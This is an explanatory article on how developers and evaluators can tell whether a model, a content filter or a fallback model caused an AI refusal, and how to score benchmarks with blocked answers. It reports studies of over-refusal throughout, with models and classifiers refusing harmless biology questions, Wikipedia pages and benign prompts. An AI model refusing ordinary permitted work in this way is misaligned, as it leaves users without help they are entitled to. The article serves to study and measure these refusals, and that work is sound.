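Researchers disagree about how far to trust models' explanations of their own behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these explanations are unlikely to reflect introspection. Asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain, and the same input can produce different explanations on different runs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations contain useful information. Seeing a model's explanations improved other models' predictions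 of its behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. However, an explanation could improve predictions without accurately describing what caused a particular answer.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes that a model's description of how it handles requests is meaningful only if it predicts what the model does. If a model attributes its refusal to the name of a poison but still refuses after the developer removes the name, the explanation was at best incomplete. An explanation that hasn't been tested this way is only a hypothesis and should not override a reason code.

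### One blocked response, field by field

Google's documentation includes an example of a blocked Gemini response but omits the status code and the prompt. The table explains the remaining fields in the order given above.

| Field | Value | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the code | Finish reason, with no block reason | The block applied to the output |
| Reason code | SAFETY | An adjustable content filter stopped the answer |
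| Dangerous content | Probability 0.95 (high), severity 0.43 (medium), blocked | This category caused the block |
| Hate speech | Probability 0.11 (negligible), severity 0.28 (low), not blocked | The hate-speech filter was probably not at its strictest setting |
| Harassment and sexual content | Negligible on both scores | Neither filter would have blocked the answer at any threshold |
| Model name | Not given | The developer must get it from the request log |
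| Output tokens | 38 tokens in the prompt and 38 in total | Google counted no output tokens |
| Wording | None | There is no message to interpret |

The conclusion about hate speech depends on the filter's scoring method. By default, the API counts severity, and its strictest threshold would have blocked a severity of "low". The developer had therefore either chosen a laxer threshold or told the API to ignore severity.

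Google's filter scored an answer here, so the model must have written something, even though the count shows zero output tokens. On Anthropic's API, the same count would mean that the classifier acted before the model wrote anything.

The scores also show that, of the four adjustable filters, only the one for dangerous content would have blocked this answer. If the developer had turned it off, one of Google's fixed filters or its citation filter might still have blocked the answer, since the response gives only one finish reason. Relaxing the filter's threshold would have made no difference, because even the laxest blocking threshold stops an answer whose probability is "high".

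## Testing which layer refused

A single response is often consistent with two or three causes. A developer can narrow them down by sending more requests and changing one thing at a time.

Suppose a museum's app refuses to answer "How did a trebuchet throw a stone?" The question is a harmless one about a medieval siege weapon, so the app should answer it. Before testing, the developer should turn off fallback so that a substitute model doesn't answer some of the requests. Sending a control question, such as one about opening hours, can also show whether the app is refusing everything.

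| Test | What a changed result suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request | Chance plays a part, often in the model's writing | Whether an output filter blocked some versions of the answer |
| Change one feature of the prompt | Some layer reacts to that feature | Which layer |
| Change one adjustable setting | The filter with that setting caused the refusal | Whether the filter made a mistake |
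| Change the host or harness | The surrounding software matters | Which part of it |
| Repeat the test on a later date | The service has changed | What the company changed |

### Repeating the request

Models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a borderline request on one run and answer it on the next. A filter usually gives the same result each time it scores the same text. Anthropic warns developers that resending a blocked request to the same model usually produces another refusal. A mixture of answers and refusals to the same request therefore suggests that the model is refusing, or that an output filter is scoring a different answer each time.

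Consistent refusals are harder to interpret, because a model can also refuse consistently. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to repeat the text of several Wikipedia pages, making the request 100 times for each page. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, but never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". Someone who tried "Anti-abortion movements" only once would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing no refusal.

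A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. If a service refuses a request five times out of five, its true refusal rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, since a service with that rate would refuse all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Twenty refusals out of 20 raise that lower limit to 86%, and 100 out of 100 raise it to 97%.

### Changing one feature of the prompt

The museum's developer could replace "trebuchet" with "windmill" and leave the rest of the request unchanged. If the app still refuses, the cause is probably in the system prompt or the exhibit text that the app attaches to every question.

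In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used matched prompts like these to test 19 models on biology. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set share the same task, but the first targets an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They sent each prompt five times. The four Anthropic models refused 43.8% of the requests about human proteins, 93.1% of those about pathogen proteins, and 100% of those about toxins or proteins from tightly regulated organisms.

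Refusal rates depended on the task as well as the target. When the target was a human protein, the Anthropic models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A filter that matched only the names of dangerous organisms couldn't produce that difference.

The matching was imperfect. In the paper's example set, the phrasing and the recommended software change along with the protein. To test one feature, a developer should keep the rest of the prompt word for word the same.

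Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, rather than to the models alone. They point out that 2,218 of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals, or 99.8%, were labelled with the same reason, "safety policy". But they automatically gave that label to any reply that a content filter had blocked, without showing it to the AI judges that classified the other replies. In a separate test with 15 plainly harmful prompts, all the Anthropic refusals were filter blocks. If many refusals in the main test were also filter blocks, the 99.8% partly reflects the labelling rule. A separate count of filter blocks would have been better evidence of which layer refused.

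The researchers also tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests. The overall refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other companies varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. This could mean that a filter largely unaffected by the system prompt determined which requests were refused. However, the Anthropic models already refused every request in the two more sensitive groups, so a stricter system prompt couldn't raise those rates. For human proteins alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%. A model trained to refuse firmly could also produce this pattern without a filter.

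Researchers have more precise ways to find the words that trigger a refusal. Feature ablation masks one word at a time and measures how the output changes. Integrated gradients uses the model's internal calculations to estimate each word's influence. SHAP, which is based on game theory, averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The test prompts included harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "strangle" a tangle of Christmas lights. Each prompt came with a note of the words likely to cause a refusal. SHAP identified these words with an accuracy of 0.82, against 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for ablation.

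These scores measure agreement with the people who marked the words, who may have guessed wrong about which words affect the model. The study covered only models with downloadable weights, and outsiders can't run integrated gradients on a closed commercial model. They can remove a word and see whether the refusal disappears, but that tests the model and its filters together.

### Changing one setting

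If the museum's host allows it, the developer can set one filter to report matches without blocking them. If the app then answers the trebuchet question, that filter caused the refusal. If the app still refuses, the filter may have been irrelevant, or both that filter and another layer may block the question. If both do, the wording or reason code may change, so the developer should compare the whole response with the original refusal.

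The model must stay the same in such a test. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used the same model answers with and without their filter. A much larger study from April 2025 shows what happens when the model changes along with the filter.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, examined how 14 models responded to requests of the form "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name. They covered 2,371 figures and the six official languages of the United Nations, using only the languages that each model supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. The study divided these into three kinds:

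| Kind | How the researchers identified it | Presumed source | Models that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The service returned a moderation error and no answer | A filter | Gemini and DeepSeek |
| Canned | The same refusal text appeared at least a set number of times | A filter | GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Wenxiaoyan |
| Generated | Another model judged the response a refusal, and its text was not common enough to count as canned | The model's training | All of them, especially YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral |

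This split requires only saved responses, not access to the companies' systems, but it sometimes assigns a refusal to the wrong source. A model can repeat a stock phrase often enough for the study to count it as canned, and a filter's message can be rare enough to count as generated. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off between the two introduces ambiguity.

The generated group also includes responses that don't reflect any policy. In some, models wrote that they didn't know the person. In one, Gemini began by explaining that two famous people were called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the judging model labelled this a refusal.

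Refusals varied with language and subject. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. A developer who tests a prompt only in English could therefore fail to reproduce a refusal that users get in another language.

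The researchers compared Gemini's responses with the adjustable filters off and at their default setting at the time, which blocked content rated medium or higher. The default setting produced far more error refusals and a higher refusal rate overall, especially for people from the United States and other developed countries. The researchers attributed the increase to the filters.

But the researchers tested Gemini Exp 1114 without filters and Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 with them, and the two versions might have refused at different rates under identical settings. The type of refusal still supports the researchers' explanation, since a model that declines in its own words doesn't produce a moderation error. To measure the filters' effect, they would have needed to run at least one version both with and without filters. The result also doesn't apply to recent Gemini models, whose adjustable filters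 are off by default.

The study also counted omissions, where a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as an accusation of war crimes. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but omitted a lot, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. Its answers were also shorter than average, which could explain some of the omissions.

### Comparing harnesses and hosts

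On 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the biology software company LatchBio published results from 10,552 runs of the model. Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's long tasks and answered only 7 of 100 on one drug-discovery benchmark.

The clearest difference between harnesses was on SpatialBench-Verified. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original benchmark, which has 146 problems based on real studies of gene activity across tissue. On the verified version, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. The model was the same in both, so its training alone can't explain the gap.

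The two harnesses may give the model different instructions and tool descriptions, which Anthropic's classifiers also read. The harnesses may also make different numbers of requests, which could explain the whole gap even if a request were no more likely to be blocked in Pi than in Claude Code. Suppose each request has an independent chance of about 1.8% of being blocked. If Claude Code made ten requests per task, 16.8% of its tasks would be stopped. If Pi made about 37 requests per task, 49.3% of its tasks would be stopped.

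Fallback to another model could also affect the comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that on another benchmark, the earlier Fable 5 switched models during some tasks with no record in the response itself. LatchBio doesn't say how it configured fallback in either harness or how it counted tasks where the model switched. If one harness switched models more often and LatchBio counted those tasks as answered, that harness's refusal rate would look too low.

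Pi produced more refusals than Claude Code on every benchmark that LatchBio ran in both harnesses. But with the older Opus 5, Claude Code produced more refusals on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Neither harness always produces more refusals, so a result for one model may not apply to the next.

LatchBio also used timing to infer which layer had acted. Most refusals on biosecurity tasks were nearly instant, which suggested to LatchBio that the input classifier was responsible. On its other benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands.

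The inference about biosecurity tasks is plausible, but speed alone doesn't prove it. A model can write a one-line refusal quickly, and an output filter can stop an answer after a few words. A stop reason of "refusal" with zero output tokens would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that the model's own refusals also produce that stop reason, which conflicts with the company's guide to stop reasons. If the billing guide is right, a tester should also check the category, which identifies the classifier that blocked the request.

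Timing is even less informative for refusals that came during a task. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, and the harness runs it and sends the result back in a new request. A request filter can block the fifth request after the model has written thousands of tokens. Anthropic also has classifiers that can stop an answer partway through. To tell these cases apart, LatchBio would need the number of output tokens in the blocked response alone, not the total for the task.

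LatchBio noted that in 40% of the mid-task refusals, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for gene-activity data. LatchBio took this as a sign that the model had seen the raw data before the block. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the data caused the block, because the model may have opened such files just as often in tasks it completed.

Running the same prompts on a control model can rule out some explanations for a refusal. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test of 120 multiple-choice questions in Claude Code. The service blocked 43 of them for Fable 5, including all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same harness, so neither the questions nor the harness was enough to cause the blocks.

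Switching from Fable to Opus changes both the model and its classifiers, so this control can't show which one caused the blocks. The main evidence that a classifier caused them is that they arrived as a standard error message. Claude Mythos 5 would be a better control because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers. If Mythos 5 answered the biology questions, the classifiers would be the likely cause of Fable's blocks. Most outside testers can't make this comparison, because Mythos isn't for general use.

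Comparing hosts can distinguish refusals caused by a host's filters from those that come from the model, as *Wired*'s test of DeepSeek's R1 did. But a new host may use a different model version or different default settings, and the developer's own filters may still apply there. If the trebuchet question is refused on every host, the cause could be the model or one of the developer's filters.

Testers also need to compare labels carefully. Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a final refusal from Anthropic as "content_filter", which is also Microsoft's code for a block by its own filter. Someone who combines logs from several harnesses could easily mistake Anthropic's refusals for blocks by Microsoft's filter.

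### Monitoring refusals over time

A new refusal may not be caused by a change in the app. Running the same prompts regularly can show when a service's behaviour changes, even if the company doesn't announce it.

Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman for this purpose. It uses fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Every two weeks, it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the pages. Each week, it also sends the pages separately to OpenAI's moderation service, so the researchers can compare a filter with the models.

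The moderation service and the models reacted to different subjects. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the service's flags, including one for a page about Joe Biden's family that described a fatal car crash. GPT-4.1's refusals were concentrated on pages about American political figures. The researchers combined the two sets of results to estimate what ChatGPT's users would see, but the estimate assumes ChatGPT uses the same moderation service in the same way.

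Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no such rise, so a change in that shared filter can't explain GPT-4.1's increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion pages rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI announced neither change.

Such percentages can exaggerate a small change. The study collected about ten pages per topic, and the rise for abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1 also began refusing more abortion pages about a week later, so the researchers ran some of them 100 times. The repeated refusals make a real change more likely, but the researchers hadn't run the same pages 100 times beforehand. They suggested a possible link to a Texas bill on abortion medication, but their only evidence was the timing.

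The task itself also caused refusals. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the page as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, although it repeated hundreds of longer pages. From 15 August, the researchers shortened pages that had failed for this reason and tried again. Comparisons between results from before and after that date therefore mix changes in the models with a change in the test. The rises for Israel and abortion both came after the change.

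Repeating the 120-question test with a newer Opus model as the control would compare two models that both have safety classifiers. In June 2026, Anthropic's page on refusals named only Fable 5 as having them, but by November Anthropic listed six models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

For each test, the museum's developer should therefore record:

- the date and time
- the full model name, the host and its region
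- the version of the harness or app
- the system prompt and filter settings
- the complete response, including any reason code

With these records, a tester can repeat a test properly but can't detect every change, because a company can retrain a classifier or move its threshold without changing the model's name.

### Combining the evidence

The developer can use Bayes' rule to combine earlier experience with new evidence. They estimate how likely each cause was before seeing the evidence, multiply that by how likely the evidence would be under that cause, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

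Suppose that in the museum's past cases, the model caused 60% of refusals, a request filter 30% and an output filter 10%. The app now returns exactly the same message as in several earlier refusals, with no output tokens. The developer estimates a 5% chance of seeing this if the model refused, 90% if a request filter did and 30% if an output filter did. These figures are invented for illustration.

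| Cause | Before the evidence | Chance of this evidence | Product | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Request filter | 30% | 0.90 | 0.27 | 82% |
| Output filter | 10% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 9% |

The request filter is now the most likely cause, although the model was twice as likely at the start. This result depends heavily on the estimates. If the model often used stock phrases and the host didn't count tokens reliably, the chance that a model refusal would produce this evidence might be 0.20 instead of 0.05. The request filter's probability would then fall to 64%.

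If a repeated request produces the same message for the same reason, the repeat adds very little evidence, so the developer can't give it the same weight as the first. A different kind of test is more useful.

Suppose the developer now turns off the request filter. If that filter caused the refusal, there is a 70% chance that the app will answer and a 30% chance that another layer will refuse. If something else caused it, there is only a 5% chance that the app will answer. An answer would raise the probability that the request filter was the cause from 82% to 98%. Another refusal would lower it only to 59%, because another layer could refuse the same request even if the filter caused the first refusal.

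### Causes that outside tests cannot separate

A company that runs a filter can count the filter's blocks exactly, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* points out, but an outsider has to infer them from responses. Some causes of refusal produce the same responses in every test an outsider can run.

For example, the host and the model's developer may both run request filters that return the same message and no category. If neither filter can be turned off and the model is available on only one host, the developer of the museum's app can't tell which company blocked the trebuchet question. The same problem arises when one company runs several classifiers but returns the same code for all of them.

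A stricter threshold and a retrained classifier can also look the same to an outsider. Either could make a service start refusing the trebuchet question while still answering the one about windmills. Testing many prompts might give evidence for one explanation, but an outsider can't rule out the other without the classifier's scores.

The cause of a refusal can also be hidden when the model itself writes it. The model's training may have taught it to decline, or the host may have added an instruction that the customer can't see. Running the downloaded weights without that instruction could show which of the two caused the refusal, but a closed model's weights can't be downloaded.

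A silent safeguard may be impossible to distinguish from a weaker model. Repeated tests can confirm that answers about one subject have become worse, but they can't show whether the company limited the model on purpose, changed its training or sent the requests to a cheaper model under the same name.

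## Scoring an evaluation when answers were blocked or rerouted

The right way to score answers that a filter stopped depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone choosing a model for a chemistry app needs to know how often the service returns a correct answer, while a researcher tracking AI progress needs to know what the model can do when nothing blocks it.

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 science questions to a service. A filter blocks 80, and the model answers the other 120 and gets 108 right. The evaluator then sends the 80 blocked questions to a fallback model, which gets 68 right. These results support four different scores:

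| What the score describes | How it treats the 80 blocked questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model on the questions it answered | Leaves them out | 108 of 120, or 90% |
| The service without fallback | Counts them as failures | 108 of 200, or 54% |
| The service with fallback | Counts the fallback model's answers | 176 of 200, or 88% |
| The model alone on all 200 questions | Treats the results as unknown | Between 54% and 94% |

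Without fallback, a user gets a correct answer 54% of the time, no matter how good the model is. With fallback, the figure is 88%, but more than a third of the correct answers come from a different model.

For the model alone, the evaluator can give only a range. At worst, the model would have got all 80 blocked questions wrong, and at best it would have got them all right. If the model answered a share *a* of the questions and got a share *p* of those right, its score on the whole test lies between

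**a × p** and **a × p + (1 − a)**

The width of the range is 1 − a, the share of questions that the filter blocked. A longer test doesn't narrow the range if the filter blocks the same share.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, guessing would get about 20 of the 80 right, which raises the lower limit to 64%. If the model would do at least as well on the blocked questions as the weaker fallback model did, the lower limit is 88%. This second assumption is often plausible, but the evaluator should state it.

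"The model alone" still includes the refusals its developer trained into it. All four scores therefore count a refusal written by the model as a failure, even though such a refusal, like a filter block, can hide an ability.

### Why leaving out blocked questions is misleading

The 90% score is not a fair estimate of the model's ability, because the filter picked its 80 questions by content, not at random. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on how viruses escape immunity or how microbes resist drugs. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write data-processing code. A score based only on its answers would mostly reflect its work on model organisms and data processing.

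The bias can be upward or downward. If the 80 blocked questions were hard and the model would have got only 48 right, its true score would be 78%. If they were school biology and it would have got 78 right, its true score would be 93%.

In agentic tasks, leaving out blocked items probably tends to raise the score. Long tasks involve more requests, so they are more likely to end in a block, and they also tend to be harder.

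Models are also harder to compare, because each may have answered different questions. LatchBio found it difficult to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 for this reason. Fable 5.1 answered seven of the 100 drug-discovery tasks, so even if it had got all seven right, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 7% to 100%.

One remedy is to compare two models only on the questions both answered. This is fair to both, though the result applies only to those questions. Another is to use a third model that answered everything to estimate how hard the blocked questions were. In the example, the fallback model got 85% of the blocked questions right. If it got only 80% of the other 120 right, the blocked questions were probably a little easier, and the first model's true score may be slightly above 90%.

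Leaving out blocked items makes sense for some measurements. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports the average number of words the model writes per coding task, which a refusal would distort. It leaves out the tasks that the provider declined and states that the average covers 5 of the 7 tasks.

A similar rule applies to systems that may decline to answer. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the reject rate, the share of items on which a system withholds its prediction, and pairs it with the error rate on the rest. The same pairing suits blocked evaluations. However, a reject rate usually reflects the system's uncertainty, while a safety filter may block a question that the model would have answered easily.

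### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The release of Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, forced several evaluators to choose a scoring rule at once.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, turned fallback on. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 75.15% on the company's overall index. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. This lowered Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th, but lowered its overall index score only to 74.92%.

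If the two GPQA scores come from the same set of answers, the difference between them, 37.6 percentage points, is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 had refused. Another 6.8% of the answers were wrong, and either model could have written them, so Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. It answered between 89% and 100% of the rest correctly, which makes its score of 55.56% a very poor measure of its knowledge of science.

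The overall index barely moved because it gives little weight to the questions that the filters blocked. If GPQA Diamond had made up even a tenth of the index, its fall alone would have lowered the index by almost four points. Readers would have needed both scores to see the problem without concluding that the service was nearly useless for everything.

Vals AI lists GPQA, Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the benchmarks that fallback mainly affected. It also ranked Fable 5 first on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge, and on MMMU, which includes images, although Opus 4.8 wrote some of the answers counted in both scores.

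The usual error bars don't cover this problem. Vals AI gives a standard error of 1.94 points for the 93.18% score, about a twentieth of the difference between the scores under the two rules. According to Vals AI's *Methodology*, its error bars exclude variation from deployment settings, and the choice of fallback is one of those settings.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, also used fallback. It scored Fable 5 at 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 fell back on 9% of questions and scored 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8.

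Opus 4.8 answered the diverted 9% of questions for both scores, so the whole lead must have come from the other 91%, apart from chance differences between runs. Fallback pulls a model's score towards its substitute's. Without knowing how many diverted questions Opus 4.8 got right, a reader can conclude only that Fable 5 alone would have scored between 44% and 62%.

The rate of fallback also varied by test. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work. Anthropic's figure was under 5% of sessions. An evaluator therefore can't use the rate from one test to correct the score on another.

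### The Agents' Last Exam figures

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks that professionals had done in their own work, such as preparing financial workbooks or machining instructions. Of the 152 public tasks, Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0%, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24.0%, and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* separates the tasks that Fable 5 did by itself from those in which Opus 4.8 wrote some or all of the response:

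| Tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 22.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| All tasks | 22.0% |

The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fit the table. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined pass rate should be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. Rounding can't explain a gap that large.

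The 35% and the pass rates may count different things. Sun and colleagues ran some tasks more than once and evidently averaged the results, because Fable 5's 20.9% pass rate on one group of 55 tasks works out to 11.5 passes. A task could therefore be diverted in one run but not in another. The 35% might include every task with a refusal in any run, while the pass rates weight each run separately. This is a guess, and checking it would require the number of runs in each group.

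Fable 5's possible score depends on the share diverted, which is missing. If that share was 15%, Fable 5 alone could have passed between 19% and 35% of tasks. If it was 35%, the range is 15% to 50%. GPT-5.5's 24.0% falls inside both ranges, so the test can't show which model is more capable.

On the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, it passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. If there were about 100 such tasks, the difference is a single task. The article also compares Fable 5's 22.8% with 15.8% for the older Opus 4.8, but the 15.8% is a score on all 152 tasks, so the comparison may mix two sets of tasks.

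Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on Agents' Last Exam, with 38.2%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, produced no score because of a data policy, not because of refusals. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so the foundation declined to run its private questions.

### Claude Fable 5.1

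For the next version, Vals AI published the number of affected tasks on two benchmarks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results both with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. The effect was small on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, and very large on SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). The last three rows are calculated from Vals AI's figures.

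| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback-assisted tasks | 23 of 267 | 195 of 262 |
| Score with fallback | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score with assisted tasks as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% |
| Pass rate on unassisted tasks | 211 of 244, or 86.5% | 28 of 67, or 41.8% |
| Pass rate on assisted tasks | 16 of 23, or 69.6% | 32 of 195, or 16.4% |
| Possible score for Fable 5.1 alone | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

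The range on Terminal-Bench is narrow enough to be useful, but the one on SRE Bench, from 10.69% to 41.8%, is so wide that we can learn very little from it about what Fable 5.1 can do. Someone could truthfully cite the higher figure to advertise the model or the lower one to criticise it.

The low pass rate on assisted SRE tasks may be due to the filters blocking the harder tasks, the substitutes being worse at this work, or the switch disrupting tasks that were going well. Running Opus 5 by itself on all 262 tasks would help separate these causes. If it also did much worse on the 195 blocked tasks than on the other 67, the blocked tasks were probably harder.

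Counting every assisted task as a failure can also be too harsh on agents. An agent may send dozens of requests during a task, and a filter may block only one of them, so Fable 5.1 could do nearly all the work and get no credit. For agents, it is therefore worth reporting how much of each task the substitute did.

The effect elsewhere was about one percentage point. Vals AI's index fell from 67.87% to 66.85%, and scores on two legal benchmarks fell from 55.29% to 54.33% and from 6.67% to 5.83%.

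Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that substitute models wrote about 4% of the output tokens in its evaluation of Fable 5.1. The 8% for Fable 5 is a share of tasks, not tokens, so the two figures don't show that fallback halved. If 92 tasks take 10,000 tokens each and another eight fall back to a model that writes 5,000 tokens for each, the substitute handles 8% of the tasks but writes only 4.2% of the tokens.

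### Safety evaluations

In a safety test, refusing is the correct result, so blocks raise the score. The evaluator still has to decide whether to attribute that score to the model alone or to the whole system, including its filters.

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests. A filter blocks 70, and the model refuses 18 of the remaining 30 and answers 12. The service refused 88% of the requests. The model's own refusal rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 18%, if the model would have answered every blocked request, to 88%, if it would have refused them all.

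Crediting the model with the full 88% would be a serious mistake if another company used it without the filter, because it might answer up to 82 of the 100 requests. The lowest figure can also be misleading. In the test of Jev, the model refused only 5 harmful prompts behind the filter but 193 without it.

Testing the model alone has the opposite problem, because it misses the protection that the full service provides. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier jailbreak studies ignored filters and so may have overestimated how well the attacks work in practice.

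If a filter blocks most of the pathogen questions in a test of dangerous abilities, a low score on those questions is reassuring about the service only while the filter works. The developer is best placed to test the model without the filter. Anthropic, for example, has Mythos 5.1, the configuration of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

An over-refusal benchmark measures how often a system refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, from the newsletter tairc, describes XSTest, which Cognetti and Krishnamachari used, and OR-Bench. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

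The toxic prompts are there because models that reject more of them also tend to reject more harmless prompts. In OR-Bench's comparison of 25 models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.878, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both. A developer can therefore improve a safety score just by making a model refuse more of everything.

When a tester runs a benchmark such as XSTest through a commercial API, filter blocks and the model's own refusals both count as over-refusals unless the tester separates them, so changes in one can cancel out changes in the other. If a new version of a model refuses ten fewer of XSTest's safe prompts, but its developer adds a filter that blocks ten others, the score stays the same even though the model has improved and the filter has added false positives.

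If a filter blocks a prompt that the benchmark labels "safe", the block is a mistake by the benchmark's standard, but the provider may have deliberately written a rule that covers the prompt.

Evaluators can test a filter without any model behind it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested a range of filters on the same 7,232 prompts and reports the share of unsafe prompts that each filter catches and the share of safe prompts that it allows. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose filters are among those tested. The prompts came from XSTest, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written examples, and ToxicChat contains real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic.

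The share of unsafe prompts has a large effect on how often a block is a mistake. Suppose a filter catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. About 6% of its blocks would be mistaken on XSTest, where nearly half the prompts are unsafe, compared with about 42% on ToxicChat, where 7% are. To predict what users will experience, an evaluator needs both of the filter's rates and an estimate of what share of the service's traffic is harmful.

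The test covers only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well a filter checks answers. Some of the filters also need a written policy before they can classify anything, and Artificial Analysis wrote one for them. The policy it gave ShieldGemma, a Google filter, covered more than the four categories Google advertises. These filters' results therefore depend partly on the policy's wording, and a customer with a narrower policy might get different rates from the same filter.

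### How evaluation software treats blocks

Many evaluators use their software's default scoring rule without ever choosing one. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, by default, treats a refusal as ordinary output and passes it on for scoring. A refusal typically scores zero, so the score alone doesn't distinguish it from a wrong answer. Evaluators who keep this default are measuring the service without fallback.

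An evaluator can instead set Inspect to raise an error after a refusal. By default, the first error stops the evaluation, so the evaluator also has to set Inspect to continue after errors. The errors are then easy to find in the log, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to count them in the denominator. Leaving them out would produce the misleading 90% from the earlier example.

Retries can change the refusal rate too. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused step three times by default, while another doesn't retry at all. If a service refused half of attempts at a step and each attempt was independent, the agent without retries would fail there 50% of the time. The agent with three retries would fail about 6% of the time, because all four attempts would have to be refused. The real difference is probably much smaller, since filters usually give the same result for the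 same text, but refusal rates still aren't comparable if the retry settings differ.

When fallback is on, Inspect records which model produced each response, including later responses that came straight from the substitute. It can't record why the first model refused, because Anthropic's API doesn't return the refusal category when a fallback succeeds. An evaluator who needs counts by category may have to rerun the blocked questions without fallback.

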